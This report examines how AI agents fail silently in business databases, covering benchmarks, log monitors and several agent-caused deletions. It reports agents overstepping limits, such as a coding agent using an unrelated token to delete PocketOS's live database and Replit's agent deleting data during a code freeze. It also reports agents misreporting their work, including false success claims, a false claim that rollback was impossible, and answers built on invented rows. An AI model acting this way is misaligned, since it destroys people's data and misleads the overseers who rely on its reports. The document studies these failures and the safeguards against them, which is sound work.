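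Every task has a hidden reference solution. After a run, a program carries out that solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's database. An AI judge separately checks the agent's answer. A run passes only if the answer and the database are both right. Across 124 combinations of model, harness and tool setup, pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. The median was 83.8% on the simplest tasks and 56.6% on the hardest.

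Liu and colleagues then sorted the failures of their top-ranked system, the model Kimi K3 in a harness called DeepAgents, by type. (The ranking left out a simpler harness that scored slightly higher.) The top-ranked system failed 101 of the 420 tasks. Of the faults in its answers, 25% were wrong values or entities, 24% were extra items and 24% were missing items. Typically, the agent picked the wrong one of two records with similar names or searched with a slightly wrong filter.

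In 60% of the database-side failures, the agent wrote to the wrong record or entered the wrong value. In 28% it never made the required write, and in 11% it made redundant or duplicate writes. Not all 101 failures involved the database, and the 60% isn't broken down into wrong records and wrong values.

In roughly 27 of the 101 failures, the judge accepted the answer but the database was wrong. This estimate is based on the published rates. The judge accepted the answer in 82.4% of tasks, or about 346, and 319 tasks passed both checks. The estimate is approximate because, for another model, the results table shows slightly more tasks passing both checks than passing the answer check, which is impossible.

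Kimi K3 failed this way in another harness when a user asked it to turn off an email auto-reply. It found the right mailbox and tool, but sent the word "False" as text instead of the logical value false. The software stored the text without an error. Programs often treat any non-empty text as true, so the auto-reply stayed on. The agent reported that the auto-reply was off and quoted the stored record as proof. A check on the field's type would have caught the mistake.

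OfficePrism shows how agents fail but not how often they would fail in a real company. It covers one invented organisation, and Liu and colleagues chose 120 of the tasks partly by how models performed on them in pilot runs.

### Creating a record instead of updating one

An agent that can't find a record may create a new one. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in another invented organisation, where 11 agents with separate roles and permissions pass work to each other. The first step of one task was to update an existing IT incident, INC_051. The agent searched for it by ID, but the search tool expects an incident number, which has a different format. The search found nothing, so the agent concluded that the incident didn't exist and created a new one, INC_101.

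Other agents then updated a personnel case, sent an email and scheduled a meeting based on the new incident. INC_051 stayed unchanged, with no new assignee. Yu and colleagues saw several models do this, with incidents and with help articles, but don't report how often.

The log recorded the failed search, but an alarm triggered only by errors the agent never repaired might miss it, because creating the new incident looks like a repair. In an accounts department, the same mistake could create a second record for one supplier. The company might then pay an invoice twice, since duplicate checks often compare only invoices under the same supplier record. Letting the agent update supplier records but not create them would prevent the duplicate record.

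Agents also guess when they don't know how a database is organised. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) analyses 900 runs by three models, all now old. The weakest, IBM's Granite 4 Small, often guessed table and column names. For example, it queried a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders". Such guesses usually cause an error, which gives the model a chance to correct itself.

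A guessed filter value is more dangerous because it causes no error. Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking how the table recorded regions, got a count of zero, and gave that as its answer. In some spreadsheet tasks, it created its own table with a few invented rows and answered from those. Roig also found that models replaced missing entities with plausible alternatives.

In one database task, Granite succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was instructed to read the database's structure first. That instruction is easy to add, but the structure lists only the columns. To avoid the "SW" mistake, the agent also needs to look up which region names the table uses.

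### Two customers with the same name

Zhao and colleagues studied what agents do when two records fit a request. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but the airline has two reservations under that name. The agent should find out which one the user means before it cancels either. The table shows the share of runs, across 16 such tasks, in which agents acted without finding out. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

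| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models are much more careful when they have a reason to be. When they saw a count of two, they always opened the second record and then did not act. The vague note also stopped them, but about as often when only one record existed. A count is more useful because the agent can act when there is one match and stop when there are two.

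If the tool gives no sign of a second record, a better model may not help. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read looks the same with one matching record as with two, then

P(acts before asking | two records) = P(acts before asking | one record).

Making such an agent more cautious lowers both probabilities equally. Likewise, in the credit decision, if the tool hides the second page of invoices, the agent is as likely to approve an order for a customer with 130 open invoices as for one with 100.

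The team measured the harm in a simulated shop from tau-bench, a widely used test of agents. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as an existing one. The shop's lookup tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier models changed the customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, mostly without questioning whether the account was the right one. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

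Listing both customers cut these unquestioned errors by a factor of eight to ten, but agents then revealed the other customer's data in 30–39% of conversations. A better fix was a lookup that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. If the user was truthful, agents could not change the wrong account. They completed 66.5% of tasks, about the same as the 66.0% when the shop had only one such customer. For supplier payments, the lookup could require a tax number or bank account number instead.

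### Comparing the database before and after

OfficePrism's database check needs a reference solution. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) instead lists, for each task, the changes a correct run should make and how many of each there should be. Its program copies the database before and after the run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified records. Apart from changes to fields such as timestamps, any unlisted change fails the run, even if the agent did everything the user asked.

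For the INC_051 task, the list would contain one changed incident and no new ones. The agent left that incident unchanged and added a new one, so the comparison would have exposed both mistakes.

A company has no such list for an open-ended request, but it can write one for routine work. Recording a payment, for example, should add one payment and change one invoice, and both should match the invoice number in the request. Other people and programs change the same database, so the check has to separate the agent's changes from theirs. Many databases can hold a group of changes until the check is done, so changes that fail it never take effect.

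This comparison would not detect the mistake in the credit decision, which was in what the agent read. The change it made, approving one order, was the expected one.

### Checking what the agent read

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose inspecting the query as well as the answer. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions under each of three sets of instructions. It answered 20 to 24 correctly each time, and about half of those correct answers (11 of 20, 13 of 22 and 11 of 24) came from queries that failed the inspection.

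A faulty query can give the right answer by luck. For example, a query that doesn't exclude trial customers gives the right answer as long as the company has none. The numbers are small, and the inspection compared each query with a reference query, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives. But the test shows that a few correct answers are weak evidence that a query is safe to use every month.

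Dutta and Moharir suggest that the agent first write down which tables, filters and joins it intends to use, so that software can check the plan. For the credit decision, the software should also compare the number of rows returned with the page limit. A result of exactly 100 rows from a tool that returns at most 100 may be incomplete and should be checked.

Accountants use a simpler method, comparing an independently calculated sum, called a control total, with the sum of the records processed. A record count does the same for the number of records. Ordinary software could query the database for both figures and find 130 open invoices worth $156,000, while the agent has 100 worth $120,000. Either difference should block the approval.

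The count and the total catch different errors. If a join drops three invoices and repeats three others, the count is still 130 but the total is probably wrong. If another customer's $1,200 invoice replaces one of Hart's for the same amount, the count and the total both still match. A hash total can catch this substitution. It is the sum of numbers that nobody would normally add up, such as invoice numbers.

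As in reconciliation, the control total has to be independent of the agent's figures. A total that comes through the agent's own filter would leave out the same disputed invoices, so it is safer to take the control total from a separate record, such as the customer's balance in the general ledger.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act. The agent must have seen that each assumption behind the action holds, or the user must have confirmed the assumption or approved the action anyway. Otherwise, the agent must tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. An agent that suspects there are more invoices should fetch the second page rather than interrupt a colleague. If it finds disputed invoices and no rule on whether they count towards the credit limit, it should ask.

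Agents often don't notice that they need to ask the user for information. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests phone-operating agents on tasks where only the user knows some of the details, and even the best agent asked for only 44.3% of that information. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate computers. On its information tasks, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases.

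When agents do ask, they often ask about the wrong thing. Of the 609 questions agents asked in PersonaCUABench, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. In a bookkeeping example from *EA-Bench* (2026), the agent asked whether a credit against a bill was still pending, although the task file said it was in effect.

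*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal is unclear, although it does little to stop agents from breaking constraints. The answer also has to resolve the doubt. In the simulated shop, the two newest models made 14 changes after questioning which account was right. Ten of these followed an answer that couldn't distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

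Questions also take up people's time. If an agent that handles 2,000 invoices a month asks about one in ten, and each answer takes three minutes, someone spends ten hours a month answering. If only 24% of the questions concern missing information, as in PersonaCUABench, more than seven of those hours are wasted. The person may also start approving everything without reading it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as a resource shared by many tasks. By searching further, the agent saves that attention for other tasks, and it can do other work while it waits for an answer.

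Discouraging questions can also lower an agent's pass rate. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could ask either a supervisor or an executive whose time was more expensive. The gain per question was about 40% higher with the executive, but the overall pass rate was 56%, compared with 64.9% with the supervisor.

A simple rule is to ask when the probability of an error times the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of the question. At $60 an hour, a three-minute question costs $3. If a mistake would lose the full amount, asking about a $25,000 order is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above

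$3 / $25,000 = 0.012%,

or about one in 8,300. For a $50 invoice, the threshold is 6%. A company should therefore accept many unnecessary questions about large amounts and very few about small ones.

Agents often miss what they don't know, so their own doubt is a poor trigger for these questions. It is safer to have ordinary software require a question when two customers match and no further lookup can tell them apart, or when a control total still disagrees after the agent has fetched every page. Ahmed tested rules of this kind on 21 invented test questions. A system without the rules gave eight confidently wrong answers, while one that checked permissions, customer identity and joins gave none. Each answer took about 0.4 milliseconds, which is too fast for a language model, so the test supports the rules but doesn't show how well an agent would work with them.

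## malha: what missed errors cost, and what fixed rules catch

Fixed rules, which ordinary software applies to every record, can also look for errors that are already in the books. Agents can do this too, and they may notice problems that no rule covers. Which is better depends on what each missed error costs and how much time people waste on false alarms. A test called malha measures both in money. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) reports three studies that use malha, and in all but one of their settings the cheapest arrangement had no agent doing the audit.

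### Planted errors with a price

A program generates a fictional Brazilian company with a full year of invoices, ledger entries, monthly balances and tax filings. It adds errors, such as a duplicated entry, an invoice missing from the books, or private spending booked as a business expense. Then it recalculates the figures that depend on the changed records, so each error carries through the accounts as it would in a real company.

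The agent has to find each error and cite the record that contains it. Its score is the money the company should expect to lose after the audit, in Brazilian reais (R$):

loss = expected cost of every missed error + R$250 for every false alarm,

or, with *n* false alarms,

*L* = Σ *E*(*d*) + 250*n*,

where the sum runs over every error *d* that the agent missed. The R$250 stands for the professional time that a false lead wastes. The expected cost *E*(*d*) depends on the type of error:

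- An error of form, such as a broken file layout, costs 0.5% of the company's annual revenue.
- A wrong or missing transaction costs 5% of its value, up to 1% of annual revenue.
- An error of substance, such as private spending booked as a business expense, costs 1.75 times the value of the entry (the amount itself plus a 75% fine), multiplied by the probability that the tax authority acts on it. The main results use 15%.

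Two types of error incur both the second and the third cost.

As an example, take a company with R$4 million in revenue and three errors: a broken file layout, a R$40,000 invoice recorded at the wrong value, and R$20,000 of private spending. Missing them costs

0.005 × R$4,000,000 = R$20,000,

0.05 × R$40,000 = R$2,000, and

0.15 × 1.75 × R$20,000 = R$5,250.

An agent that finds only the layout error and raises four false alarms loses R$2,000 + R$5,250 + R$1,000 = R$8,250. An agent that finds the other two errors but misses the layout error loses R$20,000, even with no false alarms.

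These prices are rough. The fines for the first two types of error come from article 12 of *Lei nº 8.218, de 29 de agosto de 1991* (1991), in the current text published by the Câmara dos Deputados, Brazil's lower house. The formula omits the law's 50% reduction for companies in the national digital bookkeeping system that comply late but before the tax authority opens a procedure. It also charges these fines in full, as if the authority noticed every such error, but multiplies the third cost by 15%. It seems to treat the whole value of an entry as unpaid tax, which would overstate the third cost.

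### A rule checker that agents could skip

The first study used 30 companies with two errors each. The rule checker was designed to find one of them, and the other was one of four types it did not cover. Agents could make up to 60 tool calls per company, and one of their tools ran the rule checker.

Doing nothing cost R$24,360 per company on average. An agent running a DeepSeek model reduced this to R$13,955, and one running a Gemini model to R$12,331. A script that ran the rule checker and reported everything it found reduced it further, to R$9,140, though the gap between the script and the Gemini agent was small enough to be chance.

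The agents did worse largely because they used up their calls without reporting anything in about 40% of runs. The Gemini agent found 57.8% of the errors that needed judgment, while the rules found none. It also found 57.8% of the errors that the rules were built to catch, but the rules caught 93.3% of those. The agent could have found every error the rules caught by calling the checker once.

Theodoro and Theodoro then calculated the loss if the company had always run the rules first and then added the Gemini agent's findings. It would have been R$5,073, 59% less than with the agent alone and 44% less than with the rules alone. The calculation combines results from separate runs, so it doesn't show how an agent would behave if it started with the rules' findings.

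The first study also had a serious flaw, because the agents could open a file that named the types of error planted in each company. In most of the logs that Theodoro and Theodoro inspected, they did, so their scores are probably too high. A later run without the file, using a different model and another 30 companies, suggests how much it may have helped. With the same tools, including an optional rule checker, the agent lost R$35,155, compared with R$23,987 when it could open the file. Having no audit cost only slightly more, at R$39,086, while using the rules alone cost R$15,719.

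A check that the agent can skip is much like a soft limit. It is safer for the company's own software to run the rules every time, outside the agent's budget, and pass the agent the results, as in the second study.

### Four more rules

The second study added scanned documents at three quality levels. Some errors were visible only in the scans, such as a delivery stamp from January on an invoice booked in December. The agents started with the rule checker's findings, could search the records freely, and had three tries at each of 30 companies. The table shows the average loss per company.

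| Arrangement | Clean scans | Mildly noisy | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, no access to scans | R$15,719 | R$15,719 | R$15,719 |
| Original rules with text recognition | R$6,241 | R$7,991 | R$11,070 |
| Best agent | R$5,699 | R$6,447 | R$5,986 |
| Strong rules | R$108 | R$1,858 | R$4,937 |

The best agent ran GLM 5.3 Flash, an inexpensive model, and could view the scanned images. Compared with the original rules, it reduced the loss by more than R$9,000 at every level and cost about four US cents per company. A business with only basic checks would gain a lot from such an agent if its books resembled these.

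The strong rules add four checks to the rules with text recognition. The first flags words in the ledger that suggest private spending, and the second flags money left in a temporary account in December. The third compares a document's date with the month the company booked it, and the fourth flags tax credits on purchases whose codes don't allow them. Theodoro and Theodoro had classed most of these errors as needing an agent's judgment, but on the clean documents the four rules caught all of them and raised no false alarms of those types.

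They wrote the four rules after seeing what the earlier versions had missed in the same 30 companies, which gave the rules an unfair advantage. The third study used new companies, and the strong rules still did well, with a loss of R$682 on clean scans. But the same program generated those companies, and the rules look for some of the same keywords that the program uses to write the errors. Real errors would be much more varied, so a loss of R$108 is weak evidence of what such rules would achieve in a real company. On noisy scans, the strong rules' lead over the agent was also too small to rule out chance.

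The second study tested another safeguard, which rejected any finding unless the agent had retrieved the evidence it cited. This made no clear difference, because the agents already raised few false alarms. For one agent, missed errors accounted for 98.5% of the loss.

### Using the model to read pages

The strong rules did worse on noisy scans because the text recognition software misread them. The third study therefore also used GLM 5.3 Flash to transcribe each page once, then applied the strong rules to that text. The table gives the average loss on noisy scans for 60 new companies, with one run each.

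| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Original rules, then an agent that sees the scans | R$7,458 |
| Strong rules | R$4,514 |
| Strong rules, then an agent that sees the scans | R$3,835 |
| Strong rules, with software that first cleans up the scans | R$2,059 |
| Strong rules, with pages transcribed by the model | R$682 |

With the transcripts, the rules found 121 of the 123 planted errors and lost the same amount as on clean scans. Every company did at least as well with this arrangement as when an agent followed the same rules, and 54 of the 60 did better.

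This is good evidence for fixing the reading step first, but it doesn't prove that the model audits badly, because the agent saw smaller images than the transcriber and was limited to 25 tool calls. Nobody tested an agent on the transcribed pages, so it is unclear whether one would have improved the results. Artificial noise may also be easier to read through than the creases in a crumpled receipt.

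The third study also failed one of its own checks. A separate program had to confirm every planted error from the company's files, but it confirmed only 121 of the 123. Theodoro and Theodoro therefore treated the results as exploratory, as they had committed to do in advance. They also retracted two claims from the second study that did not hold up with the new companies. One was that looking at the scans helped an agent more than reading the recognised text. The other was that an agent looking at the scans beat basic text recognition when the scans were noisy. In the second study, companies with more scan errors also tended to have more scans, so the number of scans could have given the agents a hint, though nobody found an agent using it.

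### When false alarms outweigh the catches

In the table above, adding an agent to the strong rules reduced the average loss by R$679. But it raised the loss for 45 of the 60 companies and lowered it for only nine. Across all the companies, the agent found nine errors that the rules had missed and raised 123 false alarms.

The nine errors were worth about R$71,500 in total, and the false alarms cost 123 × R$250 = R$30,750. The average gain disappears if a false alarm costs more than

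R$71,500 / 123 ≈ R$581.

At R$1,500 each, the highest price in the study, adding the agent would leave the average company R$1,883 worse off. A business can do its own calculation by recording how long its staff spend on each alert, and the price of the model barely matters by comparison.

The ratio of about 14 false alarms per catch may be unusually bad. The agent was told that a rejected finding carried no penalty, which encourages guessing. Nobody checked the false alarms by hand, and some may have been reasonable questions about odd-looking invented data. The third study tested only one model with one set of instructions, and none of the three studies measured how a human accountant would do.

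### Errors outside the rules

The best argument for using an agent is that it may catch errors the rules don't describe. To test this, Theodoro and Theodoro froze the strong rules, then changed how the evidence for four types of error appeared in 30 more companies. The rules found none of these 60 errors, while an agent working from clean scans found 35. The average loss was R$15,426 with the rules and R$7,912 with the agent.

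All of the agent's advantage over the rules came from date errors on delivery stamps. The changed stamps gave the month by name, while the rule recognised only dates with slashes. The agent caught all 15. On the three error types where the wording had changed, it found 20 of 45: 14 of 15 leisure receipts, four of 15 purchases that didn't qualify for a tax credit, and two of 15 private expenses in the ledger. Without the date errors, the rules were R$927 cheaper on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

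One more pattern would fix the rule, which is why Theodoro and Theodoro discount the date result, but the result still matters in practice. A supplier can change its date format at any time, and a rule that silently skips dates it can't read will then miss every late delivery from that supplier. The rule should instead report any date it can't read. An agent could also review a sample of documents to find missing patterns for staff to add to the rules.

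Some decisions are harder to write as a fixed rule, such as whether a dinner was for business or whether a donor has actually given permission to spend restricted money. But an agent's judgment is unreliable on these decisions too. In APEX-Accounting, one of the strongest models got the donor question wrong.

### Detectors that read agent logs

Other monitors examine the agent's log instead of the books and estimate whether the run failed. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on thousands of logs from a stock market assistant and a research assistant. The best detector correctly classified 98% of runs for the first assistant and 95% for the second. Its results imply false alarms on about 0.4% and 12% of their normal runs, respectively.

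Detecting these faults was easier than detecting a wrong payment. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as faulty if it used the wrong tools, called any tool or agent more than once, or contained an error, so many of the faults can be detected from the number of steps and tool calls. An agent that pays $100,000 instead of $1,000 in the usual number of steps would look normal. Most of the few faulty runs that the detectors missed were like this, short and similar to successful runs.

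Runs in which the agent claims success but the database shows otherwise are harder to catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer service runs and trained a simple detector on the words in them. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs the detector rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of these false claims, and half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms. Reviewing 20% would catch 89%, but more than two-thirds would be false alarms.

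Advani compares this with an AI judge that read the conversations and caught only 13% of false claims at the same 10% review rate. The comparison is unfair because the published figures imply that about 45% of the judge's test runs were false claims, against 7% of the detector's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. A fairer measure is how often a monitor rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, where guessing scores 50%. The detector scored 83% and the best of five judges 64%. The judges tended to accept claims from agents that sounded confident. But the detector's score dropped below 70% when it moved from airline to retail conversations without new training examples.

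False alarms become a bigger problem as agents improve. If a detector catches a share *r* of failures and raises false alarms on a share *a* of good runs, and a share *f* of all runs fail, then the share of alerts that are real is

*rf* / (*rf* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a detector that reads the model's internal activity, which customers who rent a model usually can't see. When it raised false alarms on 10% of good runs, 25% of its alerts pointed to real failures if one run in 20 failed, and 6% did if one in 100 failed. Those figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures.

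Suppose an agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong. This detector would catch about 13 of the 20 failures and raise

0.10 × 1,980 = 198

false alarms. At malha's price of R$250 each, they would cost R$49,500, or about R$3,900 for every failure caught. That would be worthwhile for large payments but not for small ones. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using such scores to decide which runs people review first.

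Fixed rules can also do better than statistical monitoring. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a check that recalculates the total in an agent's answer from its tool results. The check caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs, while a statistical monitor on the same runs caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the good ones. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share caught to 96%. On a later set of runs, the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 good runs. With a sample this small, the true false alarm rate could still be 2%.

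The checks also don't need retraining for each model. When Dubey moved a statistical monitor from one model to another without recalibrating it, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of good runs. A company that switches models every few months would have to recalibrate such a monitor each time.

Dubey also used the alarms to repair runs before the agent delivered its answer. The software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and had it continue from there. This fixed 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again. The recalculation can't catch a plausible but wrong amount that came from a tool. Catching that error requires an independent record, as in reconciliation.

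## PocketOS: a production database deleted by a coding agent

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and the founder, Jer Crane, alerted the hosting company within ten minutes. The silent failure came just before the deletion, when the agent apparently assumed that it was removing test data and none of the software it used indicated otherwise.

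### One request

PocketOS had a production system, which customers used, and a staging system, where developers tested changes. Both ran on servers rented from a company called Railway. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, which usually means that a stored password or key isn't the one a service expects. Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It needed a token to do this, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services.

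The agent then sent a single volumeDelete request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The token was valid and the volume existed, so Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning 3d2c42fb, which didn't show that the volume held live customer data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which agrees with Crane's on the command, the token and the target. The agent's reasoning is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some caution because part of the story comes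 from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation of an earlier step is a plausible account written afterwards, and it may not match what led to the step. Still, the guess fits the circumstances, since an agent working in staging had no obvious reason to delete live data on purpose.

### Two days without the data

The backups disappeared with the volume. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane concluded that they were gone, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. The newest clients were missing from the restored database, but they were still in Stripe, which kept billing them.

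More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The deletion still caused two days of disruption, and the weekend's new bookings presumably had to be merged into the recovered database.

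Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". But Crane's first post already quotes a reply from Cooper on X, so the 30 minutes measure how long the recovery took once the two men were in direct contact, not how quickly Railway responded to the deletion.

Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says whether Railway restored the data from the customer's backups or from its own off-site copies. Abdelwahab writes that the request only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps the off-site copies in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks about a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, and an employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent. If the off-site copies included that volume, the employee either didn't know about them or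 couldn't offer them. PocketOS may have got its data back partly because Crane's post was so widely read (6.8 million views by the following Wednesday), which a company can't count on.

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

A similar deletion had made news in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which lets people write and run software in a browser. According to Prisma, which makes database tools, the agent wiped a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

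Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him he couldn't roll the database back, because it had destroyed all the earlier versions. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked. Agents' false reports usually claim success, as in the ThinkingBox tests, but a false report of failure can also do harm. Somebody who believes it may spend days retyping records, or overwrite the copy they could have restored. After a deletion, it is better to ask the hosting company and try the restore function than to ask the agent.

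Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and make the agent search Replit's documentation, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. He also pointed out that Replit already had a one-click restore. The separation is the most important change because it still works when the user forgets to switch modes and the agent misreads the documentation.

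### Why an instruction in the prompt didn't help

Both agents had instructions against what they did. Lemkin had told his agent about the freeze. Crane's agent had rules against guessing and against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

An instruction works only if the model identifies when it applies. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover the deletion. Better wording would fix that gap, but not the problem with the rule against guessing. That rule depends on the agent to identify its own guesses, and an agent that mistakes an assumption for a fact won't apply it.

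Good instructions do make mistakes rarer, as Roig's database tests showed, but rare mistakes still happen. Suppose an instruction cuts the chance of a destructive error from one in 1,000 sessions to one in 10,000. A team that runs 10,000 sessions a year still has a

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

chance of at least one. If the agent has no credential that can delete the database, the chance that it will send a successful delete request is zero, whatever it believes.

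Software that inspects commands before they run is a stronger safeguard than a prompt, but it can still miss a destructive command. Crane notes that Cursor advertised guardrails against tool calls that could destroy production systems, but he doesn't establish why they didn't stop this one. They may have missed it because the agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the deletion appeared only in the text of the request.

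The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a command that was even harder to judge from its text. In July 2026, Claude Code was clearing a cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. Its command used a placeholder for the folder's name. The shell, the program that runs commands, filled in the placeholder while it was still empty, so "delete everything in this folder" became "delete everything". A filter checking the command as written would have seen only the placeholder. The agent noticed files disappearing and tried to stop the process, but a safety filter blocked it twice, and the deletion ran for about four minutes until the user shut the system down. The society permanently lost about 15% of its archive. The blog relays the victim's report and makes at least one technical error (deleting files doesn't give a command extra privileges), so the details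 may not be reliable.

### Separating test and live systems

PocketOS had separate staging and production systems, but one token worked on both. Separating the systems protects production only if staging credentials don't work there. With that restriction, a request to delete a production volume would have failed with an error message, and the agent or Crane could have discovered that the assumption was wrong before it did any harm.

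Newer models make the same mistake. In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The problem is therefore not confined to a few famous incidents, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of agents in use.

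Links between the two systems can also defeat the separation. In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options, which included rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent mistook junctions for real folders and followed them into the live files. Junctions are links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The deletion also ruined the project's version history. The only source for the story is a Reddit post that its author has since removed, but the error it describes is plausible. A test environment on another machine, with no link to the live files, would have protected them.

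### A token for web addresses that could delete a database

Crane writes that Railway's tokens were all "effectively root", meaning each could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. The token in Crane's file covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make these options obvious.

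Each of them seems to be partly right. Railway did offer limits on where a token worked. But of the kinds Abdelwahab lists, only a login method for outside applications limits what a token can do, and that was the limit PocketOS needed. Customers' web addresses presumably lead to the production system, so a token for managing them has to work there. Restricting it to that environment would have protected PocketOS's other projects but left this database exposed. A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion.

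An agent can use any credential it can read, whoever created it and for whatever purpose, so where people leave their tokens also matters. Railway's newer connection for AI tools keeps tokens off the user's disk, makes them expire quickly, and prompts the user to choose which projects to open. Abdelwahab adds that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" through this connection because the tools are predefined.

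Narrow permissions don't prevent every such mistake, because an agent can do a lot of damage with the permissions it needs. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux describes asking an agent, apparently Railway's own, to install the program LiteLLM beside a live application. The agent created a new database for LiteLLM but then gave it the address of the live one, and the program overwrote the live database. The job required setting a database address, so permissions limited to the job would still have allowed the mistake. Putting LiteLLM in a separate project, with no access to the live database's address, would have been safer.

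### Deletion that waits 48 hours

When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours so that they could undo the deletion. The API had no such delay. Railway had documented this difference and apparently hadn't seen it as a serious danger, though Cooper blames a "legacy endpoint", which suggests an old endpoint that Railway had overlooked. In the support thread about the deletion of 13 April, the employee quotes the API's documentation on permanent deletion and explains that the 48 hours apply only to the dashboard.

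Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, reports that the 48-hour delay on deletions now also applies to the API. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. The delay would probably have been the easiest of all the measures for saving PocketOS's data, because Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes and could have undone the deletion himself. It also doesn't depend on anyone judging correctly what the agent is about to do.

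Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices in time. A delay works best if the data becomes unavailable at once but stays on the disk, because the application then breaks and people complain. People may not notice that an archive of old invoices is missing until the next audit. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before most finance departments are back at work. For records it seldom opens, a company could reasonably choose 30 days, though it would have to store them a little longer.

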